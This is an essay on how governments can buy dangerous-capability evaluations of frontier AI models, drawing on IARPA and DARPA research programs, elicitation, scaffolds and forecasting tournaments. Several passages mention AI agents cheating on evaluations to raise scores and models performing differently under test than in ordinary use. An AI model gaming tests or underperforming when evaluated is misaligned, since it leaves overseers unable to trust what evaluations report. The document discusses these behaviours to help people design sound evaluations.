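# Buying AI Evaluations for Government: Lessons from Intelligence and Defense Research Programs

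## How research agencies run competitive programs, and what governments now commission

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a chemical weapon. Governments want these tests for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable available. Some also want to know whether a model could act beyond human control. Much of the expertise is outside government, in nonprofit evaluators, universities and security firms, so public bodies have begun to commission part of the work.

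A government buying AI evaluations has few earlier contracts to copy. The closest precedent is probably the way American defense and intelligence agencies buy research. Two of them, DARPA and IARPA, have long set numerical targets in advance, paid competing teams to work on the same hard problem, and brought in a separate group to measure the results.

### DARPA and IARPA

The US government created the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. It is part of the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. DARPA reports a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has asked Congress for $5.039 billion for 2027. The armed services are its customers only in a loose sense. According to *The DARPA Model*, a book about the agency, DARPA works closely with the services but serves none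 of them directly, and it accepts risks that they might not.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), created in 2007, follows the DARPA model. It belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Those agencies wanted the kind of edge that DARPA had long given the military, according to IARPA's *Our Mission*, and they gave IARPA a mandate to work across all of them. IARPA has no operational mission. It passes research results to the intelligence agencies to apply, according to its *About Us*. Its best-known program is probably ACE, a tournament in forecasting world events.

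Both agencies pay other people to do the research, partly because their own staffs are too small to do it. Around 2016 DARPA had about 220 government employees. Nearly 100 of them were program managers, who oversaw about 250 programs, or two or three each, and generally stayed three to five years. An agency couldn't staff its own laboratories in quantum computing, vaccines and radar with so few people on such short terms. Jason Matheny, who became IARPA's director in 2015, said in Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps* that the arrangement appealed to him as a manager because he could multiply his own research effort by a hundred by funding a hundred scientists and engineers.

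Funding outside teams also lets an agency try several approaches to one question at the same time. Many IARPA programs are tournaments in which research teams compete on a problem, Matheny said in *How IARPA predicts the unpredictable* (Corrin, 2015). An agency that enters no team of its own has no favorite method to protect when the results are scored. It also has to define success before it signs any contracts, because it can't clarify a vague goal with several outside teams as informally as a laboratory director can with staff. In an overview of its method, IARPA listed clear and measurable goals, independent testing, open competition, and the involvement of intelligence agencies from start to finish. Anyone commissioning a test of an AI model would want most of these features.

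### One program from start to finish

IARPA's ReSCIND program is a good example to follow, partly because it also concerns cyber attacks. Its premise is that most serious attackers are human and make human mistakes. For example, they dislike losing ground more than they like gaining the same amount. IARPA wanted network defenses that provoke such mistakes and so waste an attacker's time.

A program begins with a program manager, in this case the researcher Kimberly Ferguson-Walter. IARPA's *Our Program Managers* describes the job as developing a new concept for an intelligence problem, setting the goals, writing the criteria for testing, and managing the research to the end. The same person therefore frames the question and decides what will count as an answer. This gives a program a single clear purpose, but it also means that a badly framed question can go uncorrected for years.

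IARPA held a day of briefings for possible bidders in February 2023 and published *Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses (ReSCIND) Program* (2023) on 11 April. The document is a broad agency announcement, a type of US research solicitation that states a problem and its metrics and invites different approaches. Bidders had 45 days to submit proposals, and IARPA would not evaluate any that didn't cover all three phases and all five technical challenges. The government expected to make several awards but kept the right to fund every proposal or none. A Navy office in San Diego handled the contracting.

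The announcement required each team to have, by the end of phase 2, at least five defenses that worked early in an attack and five that worked after the attacker had got in, though one defense could count toward both. IARPA also named seven ways in which a defense might change an attacker's behavior and set a threshold for each. A team had to meet every threshold but could use different defenses to do so. The standard was generally a medium effect size, and phase 3 called for larger effects. An effect size is the gap between two groups relative to the ordinary spread within them, so a large one is hard to attribute to noise.

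IARPA lists five lead performers (its term for the teams it funds): Charles River Analytics, GrammaTech, Peraton Labs, Raytheon's research center and SRI International. IARPA assigned the scoring to a separate test-and-evaluation team from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and MITRE. It had restricted that role to government staff and to research centers that work for the government under long-term arrangements, which kept out commercial firms that might want to bid for the research. The program was to run for 45 months.

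| Phase | Length | What the performers produce | How the test-and-evaluation team scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | Experiments on which biases affect attackers, with software to detect and provoke them | Experts grade the designs and findings; the team checks effect sizes against the raw data |
| 2 | 15 months | Working defenses for early and late stages of an attack | Skilled attackers work against the defenses in controlled experiments |
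| 3 | 12 months | Software that chooses among defenses by itself, and models that predict attackers | The team checks predictions against test data and holds an open hacking competition |

Each performer was to get its own copy of the simulated network to practice on by the tenth month, and a leaderboard would track both self-tests and official results. But the examiners ran a separate copy that no performer could enter, and they did not disclose its full configuration. IARPA also reserved the right to run extra tests at any time without notice.

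IARPA also limited the competition between performers. They were to receive the results of the first official test in phase 2 so that they could improve before the next one, and at the start of phase 3 each had to share its defenses with the others. IARPA was paying for the best defense that anyone could assemble, and choosing a winner was at most a means to that. It also required enough rights in the software for the government to modify and deploy it.

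Those rights matter for the last stage, which the agencies call transition, when an operating agency puts a result into regular use. ReSCIND's published schedule runs until the summer of 2027, so we don't yet know whether an intelligence agency will adopt any of it. A high score doesn't guarantee adoption, because the agency that must run the software didn't fund the research.

In April 2026, IARPA opened five AI programs under its Emerging Technology Accelerator, which is meant to speed up delivery to the intelligence agencies (IARPA, 2026). The programs use prototype agreements known as other transactions, according to *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026). Speed matters even more to anyone who tests frontier models, because a 45-month program would outlast several generations of them.

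### What the buyer of an evaluation receives

A harmless example shows the parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a model could help an unskilled criminal steal patient records from a small hospital. To test this safely, the supplier sets up a dummy website on an isolated machine, plants a known flaw in it, and hides a meaningless string of letters in a file that only an administrator should be able to open. The model gets ordinary software tools and two hours to find the string. If it returns the string, the supplier knows it broke in. Security specialists call this kind of test capture the flag, and ReSCIND's closing competition has the same format.

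Besides the dummy website, the ministry first needs a threat model, which is a written account of who would do the harm, by what route, and at which step an AI model would make the difference. For example, if the criminal can already buy stolen passwords but cannot find a flaw in a piece of software, the evaluation should test whether the model can find flaws. If the supplier gets the threat model wrong, the tests will measure something the ministry did not need to know, however precise they are.

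Next, the supplier builds the test items. One website would provide little evidence, so there might be forty, ranging from easy to very hard. The supplier keeps them off the public internet so that they don't end up in any model's training data.

The buyer should set the scoring rule before anyone sees a result, because the rule can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose the model finds the string on a given site in one attempt out of ten. A supplier who scores single attempts will report a success rate of 10 percent, while one who allows ten attempts and counts the site as solved if any of them works will report about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). Both figures are correct, but the higher one better reflects what an attacker who can retry freely could achieve.

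The rules also have to cover cheating. The US government's AI testing center has published research on how AI agents try to cheat on standard evaluations to raise their scores (NIST, 2026). In the hospital example, a model might find the string in a setup file that the supplier forgot to delete, which would not show whether the model could break in.

The supplier also provides the test runs, with complete logs. Much of the labor in these runs goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Finally, the supplier writes a report telling the ministry what the model achieved, how far to trust that result, and how it bears on the threat model.

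Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. The supplier sets two groups the same task, gives one group the model and the other only the usual resources, and compares their results. Methods for measuring uplift are not settled. NIST is accepting public comments on a draft guide to evaluating it until 22 February 2027.

### The main public buyers

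Four public bodies matter most as of late 2026, and they do not all buy in the same way.

The American testing center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). It began as the AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The current name follows an instruction from President Trump to federal agencies, reported at the end of September 2026 in *Trump tells federal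 agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026).

As of March 2026 the center had memoranda with three frontier laboratories, giving it privileged access to models before and after release. It had also signed research and data agreements with outside evaluators, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, for access to private benchmarks. Some of these were cooperative research and development agreements, under which a US federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and data but may not pay its partner. Through those agreements, the center can use tests that another government would have to buy. It also chairs a taskforce on the national security risks of AI, which included more than ten agencies by May 2026.

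The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, has a newer and narrower role. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), its director uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". It is unclear who will build those tests. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the order does not specify the resources for benchmarking or the roles of the organizations involved. The NSA may buy heavily from outside evaluators, or it may do nearly all the work itself.

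Both American bodies are also being reshuffled. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The NSA planned its own reorganization, starting the same month, with a new center for AI (DiMolfetta, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, 2026). A supplier with a two-year contract could easily finish it under a different office from the one that signed it.

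The buyer in Britain is the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mandate is to test advanced models for serious risks to national security and public safety, and to research ways to reduce those risks. It has also worked with its American counterpart.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises how providers of general-purpose models comply with the European Union's AI Act. The act allows the Commission to evaluate a model when other information is not enough, to appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and to demand access to the model. An evaluator working for the Commission may therefore face a company that did not want the test and whose lawyers are ready to dispute the method. The American arrangements, by contrast, depend on the developer's consent,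 and the testing provisions of Executive Order 14409 expressly do not authorize mandatory licensing.

The research agencies and the evaluation buyers already work together. NIST was one of the testing partners in IARPA's *TrojAI*, a program on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models. In 2026 DARPA, the National Science Foundation and CAISI were preparing a joint forum called AI Forge, which the NSF described as a way to connect AI companies and universities with the needs of the intelligence agencies. Buyers could therefore adopt the research agencies' practices fairly easily, and perhaps without much thought. But IARPA paid the ReSCIND teams to build defenses and then scored those defenses, whereas a government that commissions a dangerous-capability evaluation pays for the test itself, and the system being tested belongs to a company that may not be a party to the contract. It is therefore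 unclear which design choices from research programs would also work in evaluation contracts.

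## Decide whose work is scored and who gains from a high score

Teams in a research program want high scores. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for example, teams built software to find and repair flaws in open-source code. The semifinal cut 42 teams to seven finalists, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest. A team that underperformed on purpose would have hurt only its own chances of advancing, so DARPA could mostly trust that a low score reflected what the team's software could do.

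A developer whose model is tested for dangerous capabilities may prefer a low score. Some developers have made what Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, calls "if-then commitments". They promise that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, they will take steps such as improving its security or pausing the training of more powerful models. A high score can therefore be expensive, and it may also bring government attention, such as designation as a "covered frontier model".

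A developer sometimes gains from a high score. For example, some customers want a model that is good at finding security flaws, and a developer may be glad to advertise that ability. But a government can't count on this, and it usually has no contract through which it could reward the developer's effort.

A high score is therefore stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a low score. A high score shows that the model can do the tasks, provided it didn't cheat. A low score may mean that the model can't do them, or only that nobody tried hard enough to get it to do them. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, a possibility that Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* takes into account.

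The buyer therefore needs to pay someone who gains from a high score, most obviously the evaluator. The published score is for the model, but the government is paying for the evaluator's skill in drawing out what the model can do, and it should judge that skill separately. Otherwise the final report won't show whether a low score came from a weak model or a careless evaluator.

### How far effort moves the score

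Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says elicitation can mean generating several answers and choosing the best, or building a scaffold, as well as improving prompts and tools. A scaffold is the software around a model that structures its work, for example by making it plan before it acts.

The effects can be large. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a popular set of hacking tasks on which the reported success rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o was at most 40 percent. A team that included Petrov and Volkov raised it to 92 percent with the same model after five weeks of work.

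More recent evidence on scaffolds is mixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office-style tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy by 28 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software defect may have spoiled, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so planning may not explain the whole difference. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

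In some cases the scaffold mainly changes the cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two models with three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Success rates for a given model differed by at most 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and evaluators use them to measure computing budgets. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found differences in efficiency of up to 100 times. This matters for any evaluation with a spending limit, because a model with a wasteful scaffold may reach the limit before it finishes tasks it is able to solve.

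In cybersecurity, a model's results depend heavily on its token budget. *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 percent of AISI's narrow hacking tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, here the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best models it tested, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, so a government that saw only the low-budget result would greatly underestimate what those models can do.

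Larger budgets don't help on every benchmark, however. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the budgets typical of published evaluations with much larger ones. The larger budgets added about 12 points on average both on a set of very hard mathematics problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They added about 1 point or less on two software benchmarks and a medical one. The mathematics result rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The software benchmarks already had generous budgets, which left less to gain. AISI reports a gain of about 25 percent on the same two benchmarks from raising a much smaller budget tenfold.

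McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit further answers within a run added between 6 and 17 points on the five benchmarks where they measured the effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it was not. An evaluation should therefore give the model about as much feedback as the attacker in its threat model would get. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack worked, while someone growing cells in a laboratory may wait days.

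There is no standard correction for weak elicitation. A buyer can't just add 20 points to the score, because the right correction could be zero or fifty. The buyer has to pay for the elicitation effort and state the budget, and preferably have more than one team do the work.

### Three competitions a buyer could hold

When IARPA is uncertain about methods, it usually runs a tournament. A government could adapt tournaments to AI evaluations in three ways, depending on what it wants people to compete at.

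| What teams compete to do | Performer | Who scores | What the buyer rewards | How a team could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit the most capability from one model | Evaluation teams | The buyer or a separate test team, on tasks the performers have not seen | The highest success rate within a fixed budget | Feeding the model human solutions; exploiting loopholes in the tasks |
| Build the best test | Test writers | Subject experts, with trial runs on several models | Sound tasks that distinguish capable models from weak ones | Writing tasks that are hard only because they are flawed |
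| Predict results before anyone knows them | Forecasters | The buyer, by a formula fixed in advance | The smallest error | Using inside information; influencing the result |

**Eliciting the most from one model.** Petrov and Volkov, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, held a competition of roughly this kind in March 2025, with a prize pool of $7,500. AI agents had 48 hours to solve 20 hacking challenges. The organizers had set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19. Relying on that agent alone would have given a much lower estimate of what AI could do.

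More effort did not reliably lead to a higher score in that event. Of the teams that reached 19, one had spent about 500 hours on its agent and another had spent 17 hours. A third came from a frontier AI laboratory, so developers do sometimes work hard for a high score in public. Professional security firms showed less interest. Palisade invited nine startups and none accepted, though one it had not invited took part. A small prize may not attract the people a government most wants, which is one reason to consider a contract instead.

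The teams brought their own agents, so the results do not isolate the ability of any one model. To do that, a government would have to assign the same model to every team, give each the same token budget, and collect complete logs. One participant wrote prompts to stop the model from guessing the hidden string from the theme of the challenge. A less scrupulous team might have allowed the guessing, since a correct guess would earn the same points as a real break-in. A team could also write so much of its own expertise into the prompts that the score would mostly measure the team. Some of this help is legitimate, because a skilled attacker would provide it too. The buyer should decide how much help the attacker in its threat model could give, and disqualify anything beyond that.

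*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a competition to write test questions, with a $500,000 prize pool. The organizers accepted a question only if leading models failed it. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and roughly 13,000 questions went on to expert reviewers.

That filter selects for hard questions, but also for questions whose official answer is wrong, since a model that answers those correctly will fail them. Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the exam, later checked a subset of the questions and found errors in about 18 percent. The same reward would do more harm in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because it would pay test writers for tasks that every model fails, and those failures would look like evidence of safety. The buyer should instead reward tasks that a suitable human expert can complete and that strong models pass more often than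 weak ones. The buyer also needs a way to check the test against known cases.

AISI used a different reward in a bounty opened in late 2024 for tests of autonomous AI agents. Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those who passed received £2,000 for computing and built the test. AISI expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, depending on its quality and development time. This removes the reward for stumping a model, though it gives test writers some reason to exaggerate their hours. In the same bounty, AISI also offered to buy or license scaffolds, which are elicitation tools.

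The main reason to forecast results is to save time. Studies of uplift with human volunteers can take months, while frontier models advance from week to week, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). The paper proposes a statistical model that estimates uplift from a new model's scores on cheaper tests. Evaluators would then run human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate crossed a threshold. This is sensible, but fitting such a model requires a good number of past trials, and few exist. Benchmark scores are easier to forecast because there are far more of them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the best earlier results to predict how agents will do on programming and hacking tasks.

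Human forecasters have a mixed record. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the novices with access to AI models would complete all three core tasks. In fact 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecast for the AI group was 16 percent among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 40 percent among virologists.

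Experts sometimes expect too little of AI. In an earlier survey, most experts thought that no AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The same field thus underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it on lab work, and it took testing to discover both errors.

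Insiders can also exploit prediction contests. The Information reported that in December 2025, four accounts on the betting site Polymarket together made over $13,000 on the timing of a new OpenAI model, which led to suspicions that their owners had private information. OpenAI has reportedly fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. A contest to predict an evaluation's score should exclude the developer's staff, who may already have run similar tests, and the evaluators, who could bet on a low score and then produce one by doing less work.

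The first competition is probably the best place for most buyers to start, because it gives someone a strong reason to find capabilities that the developer might prefer not to find. It needs good tasks, so a buyer without them must commission some first. Forecasts are cheap enough to add to either competition, and they can help a buyer decide which expensive tests to run.

### Three teams test one model

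In a hypothetical example, a government gives three teams the same model, the same computing budget and the same 100 hacking tasks. The teams report success rates of 22, 41 and 58 percent.

The average is about 40 percent, but it depends heavily on which teams the government happened to hire. Without the weakest team, it would be almost 50 percent for the same model. A capable attacker would also look for the best method rather than use an average of three.

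The maximum is closer to what the government wants to know, but it may be too high. Suppose ten teams had equally good setups, each with an even chance of solving any of 100 tasks. Each team would expect to solve 50, but luck would typically move its score about five points up or down. The best of the ten would typically score about 58. A government that reported this figure would overstate what any of the setups could do, and the overstatement would grow as it hired more teams.

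Luck probably doesn't explain who came first, because there were only three teams and the gaps between them were wide. But the winner's score of 58 percent has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The winning team may also have adjusted its prompts to suit those particular tasks.

The government should therefore freeze the winning setup and have someone else run it on 100 new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If it now solves 51, the government should report 51 percent, with a margin of error, as its estimate of what the setup can achieve. It should not treat that figure as the model's limit, because a fourth team might do better. AISI lists new agent software and new elicitation methods among the developments that can call for further testing.

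The fresh tasks have to resemble the old ones. One of Palisade's own setups solved 19 of 20 challenges at the March 2025 event and only 5 of 62 at another competition a week later. Petrov and Volkov explain that they had not designed the setup to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the new challenges required. Another team's agent, which had also solved 19 at the first event, solved 20 of the 62. If a score drops sharply on the rerun, the government should read the logs before attributing the drop to luck or a weak model.

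Repeated runs can also reduce the role of luck on individual tasks. McFadyen and colleagues gave models five independent runs at a task and counted the task as within reach only if at least two runs succeeded. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each run will succeed at least once in five runs about 23 percent of the time, but at least twice only about 2 percent of the time. The stricter rule understates what an attacker who can retry freely could achieve, so the government should also report the tasks solved only once.

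## Set a numerical target and a baseline

To act on a success rate of 51 percent, a government needs to know how well existing tools do on the same tasks and how high the rate must be to justify acting. If it waits for the results before setting the baseline and the target, anyone who dislikes the results can argue for a different comparison.

IARPA made such decisions in advance for Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), its 2011–2015 tournament in forecasting world events. But the program's most famous result depends on a comparison that IARPA had not set as a target, and people were still arguing about it in 2022.

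### What IARPA asked for

Intelligence agencies often have too little data to build a statistical model of the events they have to forecast, such as whether a country will default on its debts, so they rely on human judgment. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), the solicitation for the tournament, noted that an average of many independent judgments is consistently more accurate than a single expert or a committee of experts, and that simple averages had proved hard to beat. Recent research suggested that giving more weight to some judgments, such as those of people with a good record, could beat them. IARPA wanted to know how much better such methods could get.

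The baseline was the unweighted average of forecasts from a group that the government's test team would recruit. The competing teams had to beat that average by 20 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and more than 50 percent in the fourth. IARPA refused to fund unweighted averages or conventional prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. No bidder could therefore be paid for reproducing existing methods.

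IARPA also controlled the questions. Each team was to nominate 50 a year, along with the sources that would settle the answers. The program manager would give all the teams the same set of about 100 questions a year, which could include some of the nominations. The questions covered politics, war, economics and science, mostly over periods of a month to a year. One sample question was whether a country would default in 2011. From the second year, the set also included conditional questions, such as how fast the eurozone would grow if that country defaulted.

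IARPA's *ACE Proposers Day Brief*, a set of slides for potential bidders, described an earlier plan in which teams would choose their own questions in the first year. A team could then have improved its score by choosing easy questions, so comparing teams' scores would have meant little.

IARPA left most of the methods to the teams, including how to recruit people, ask for their judgments and combine those judgments. A team could not pay participants for accuracy, and it could share participants with another team only if it explained how the results would stay valid. IARPA also set a separate target for clarity. By the end of the second year, users had to average at least 85 percent on a test of whether they understood the forecasts. IARPA could end any team's funding after each year.

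Five teams took part. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* page lists contractors including George Mason University and companies such as Applied Research Associates and Charles Stark Draper Laboratory. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a federal case study, reports that the teams sent their combined forecasts every day to an independent evaluator, who scored them against actual outcomes.

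### How the Brier score works

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75 percent chance and it happens. The error is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25, and the score is 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. If the event doesn't happen, the error is 0.75 and the score is 0.5625.

Another version of the score adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes. The same forecaster gave a 25 percent chance that the event would not happen, which adds another 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. On a yes-or-no question, this version is always double the first, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that ACE used the summed version. It can handle questions with three or more outcomes, but it is easy to confuse with the first. A forecaster who always says 50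 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25 on the first version and 0.5 on the summed version.

The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is p but reports q. On the single version, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes the chance is 75 percent therefore expects to score 0.1875 by saying so and 0.25 by claiming certainty. Overstating confidence can also make a score much worse. On the summed version, a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.02 if it is right and 1.62 if it is wrong.

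ACE averaged each score over the time that a question was open, which rewarded teams for being right early. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens. A team that forecasts 50 percent for 60 days and 90 percent after that scores about 0.31 (lower is better). A team that makes the same change after 20 days scores about 0.12.

The yearly targets were percentage reductions in the score. If the baseline scores 0.30 and a team scores 0.12, the team has improved on it by (0.30 − 0.12) / 0.30, or 60 percent. On yes-or-no questions, both versions of the score give the same percentage, as long as the baseline and the team are scored with the same version.

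But the percentage depends heavily on the baseline. Against a baseline of 0.15, a team that scores 0.12 has improved by only 20 percent and would just meet ACE's first-year target, although its forecasts are as good as before.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. If a contract had required only forecasting "at human level," these models could have passed or failed depending on which group was the baseline.

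### What the winning team achieved

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The published figures for its success differ, partly because they use different comparisons. Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* and the paper *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) give the winners' own figures, and the federal case study gives the official ones. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes the book at length.

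| Improvement | Compared with | Period | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Official comparison group | Year 1 | The winners, quoted by Kokotajlo |
| 78% | Official comparison group | Year 2 | The winners, quoted by Kokotajlo |
| About 70% | Official comparison group | After two years | Federal case study |
| More than 70% | Official comparison group | By the program's end | Federal case study |
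| 60% | The project's own untrained volunteers, working alone | First two years | Tetlock and colleagues |
| 40% | The other teams | First two years | Tetlock and colleagues |

The winners' figures broadly match the official ones on the main result. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the project passed the fourth-year target in its first year and every year after. He recalled yearly targets of 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, slightly easier than those in the solicitation, but his team beat both sets.

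It is harder to say how far behind the other teams were. According to the case study, the project's improvement was greater than that of the other four combined. If "combined" means the sum of their improvements, the other teams averaged less than 18 percent, which is below even the first-year target. That is hard to reconcile with a lead of only 40 percent over them. A forum post, *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, asked for each team's Brier score in each year after a search had turned up only vague statements. IARPA could have prevented much of this confusion by publishing a table of raw scores.

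The project ran experiments inside the tournament that help explain why it won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

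Training and teamwork both helped. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues compared forecasts made in the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.39 (lower is better), trained people working alone 0.36, untrained people in teams 0.32, and trained people in teams 0.28. The effect of training was less consistent than that of teamwork, and in the last week of a question, trained and untrained teams did equally well. But the benefit of training seems to have lasted. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that the project tested training in all four years and that it improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent.

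In the second year, the project put its 60 best forecasters from the first year into five elite teams. These "superforecasters" averaged 0.19 in the same middle weeks, about half the score of untrained people working alone. Their success in a second year is good evidence that they had skill as well as luck. But the project put all 60 into elite teams instead of randomly assigning some to work alone, so the result doesn't show how much of their lead came from talent and how much from working together.

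The largest gain came from the method of combining forecasts, which Tetlock and colleagues credit with a 35 percent improvement over a plain average, on top of roughly 10 percent each from recruitment, training and teamwork. The method gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the result toward 0 or 100 percent. In the case study's example, an average of 70 percent might become 90 percent. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters know different things, because if ten people have each seen different evidence and all say 70 percent, the evidence as a whole probably supports a higher figure. However, one expert told Kokotajlo that later data suggested the adjustment's success in the tournament was a fluke.

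A buyer of evaluations could ask the supplier to run the same kind of experiment, varying the model, the tools and the token budget one at a time to show how much each adds to the score.

After the second year, IARPA stopped funding every team except Good Judgment, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. IARPA had warned in its solicitation that it would not invite back teams with only minor improvements. But the scores measured whole teams, including their ability to attract volunteers, and four of the five had trouble recruiting and keeping enough people. Tetlock attributed the other teams' results to poor management, not a lack of expertise. Some had good ideas, such as a way to tell which forecasters were contributing and which were relying on the rest of the group. The intelligence agencies made little use even of the winning method.

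### Did volunteers beat analysts with secret information?

The best-known claim about ACE is that its top forecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30 percent, even though the analysts could read classified material. Buyers of expert judgment often hear this claim, which would be remarkable if true.

David Ignatius made the claim public in his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on 1 November 2013, citing an unnamed participant in the project. The column did not give the number of questions or the scoring method. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, later repeated a figure of over 30 percent in a white paper, *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021).

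The main evidence that outsiders can examine is a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues. They compared Good Judgment's forecasts with those of the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where analysts with access to classified information traded on world events. The project's best methods were 34.7 percent more accurate than the market on 139 questions between the fall of 2013 and early summer 2014, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two Good Judgment executives, in a clarification of the company's claims.

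Ignatius can't have relied on most of this, because fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when his column appeared. He may have seen results from an earlier year, but the company doesn't know whether he did.

The study's winning method combined the forecasts of superforecasters with those of many ordinary volunteers, so the study also did not test superforecasters on their own. Arb Research (2022) criticized the 30 percent claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, but at first also treated the result as one for superforecasters alone, and corrected this after a reader objected.

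Arb's main criticism is that the study compared different methods as well as different people. The analysts used a prediction market, while the volunteers' best result came from a weighted poll whose forecasts were pushed toward 0 or 100 percent. Good Judgment also ran its own market, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Forecasters | Prediction market | Weighted poll |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts with classified access | 0.23 | Not tested |
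| Good Judgment's volunteers | About the same as the analysts | 0.15 |

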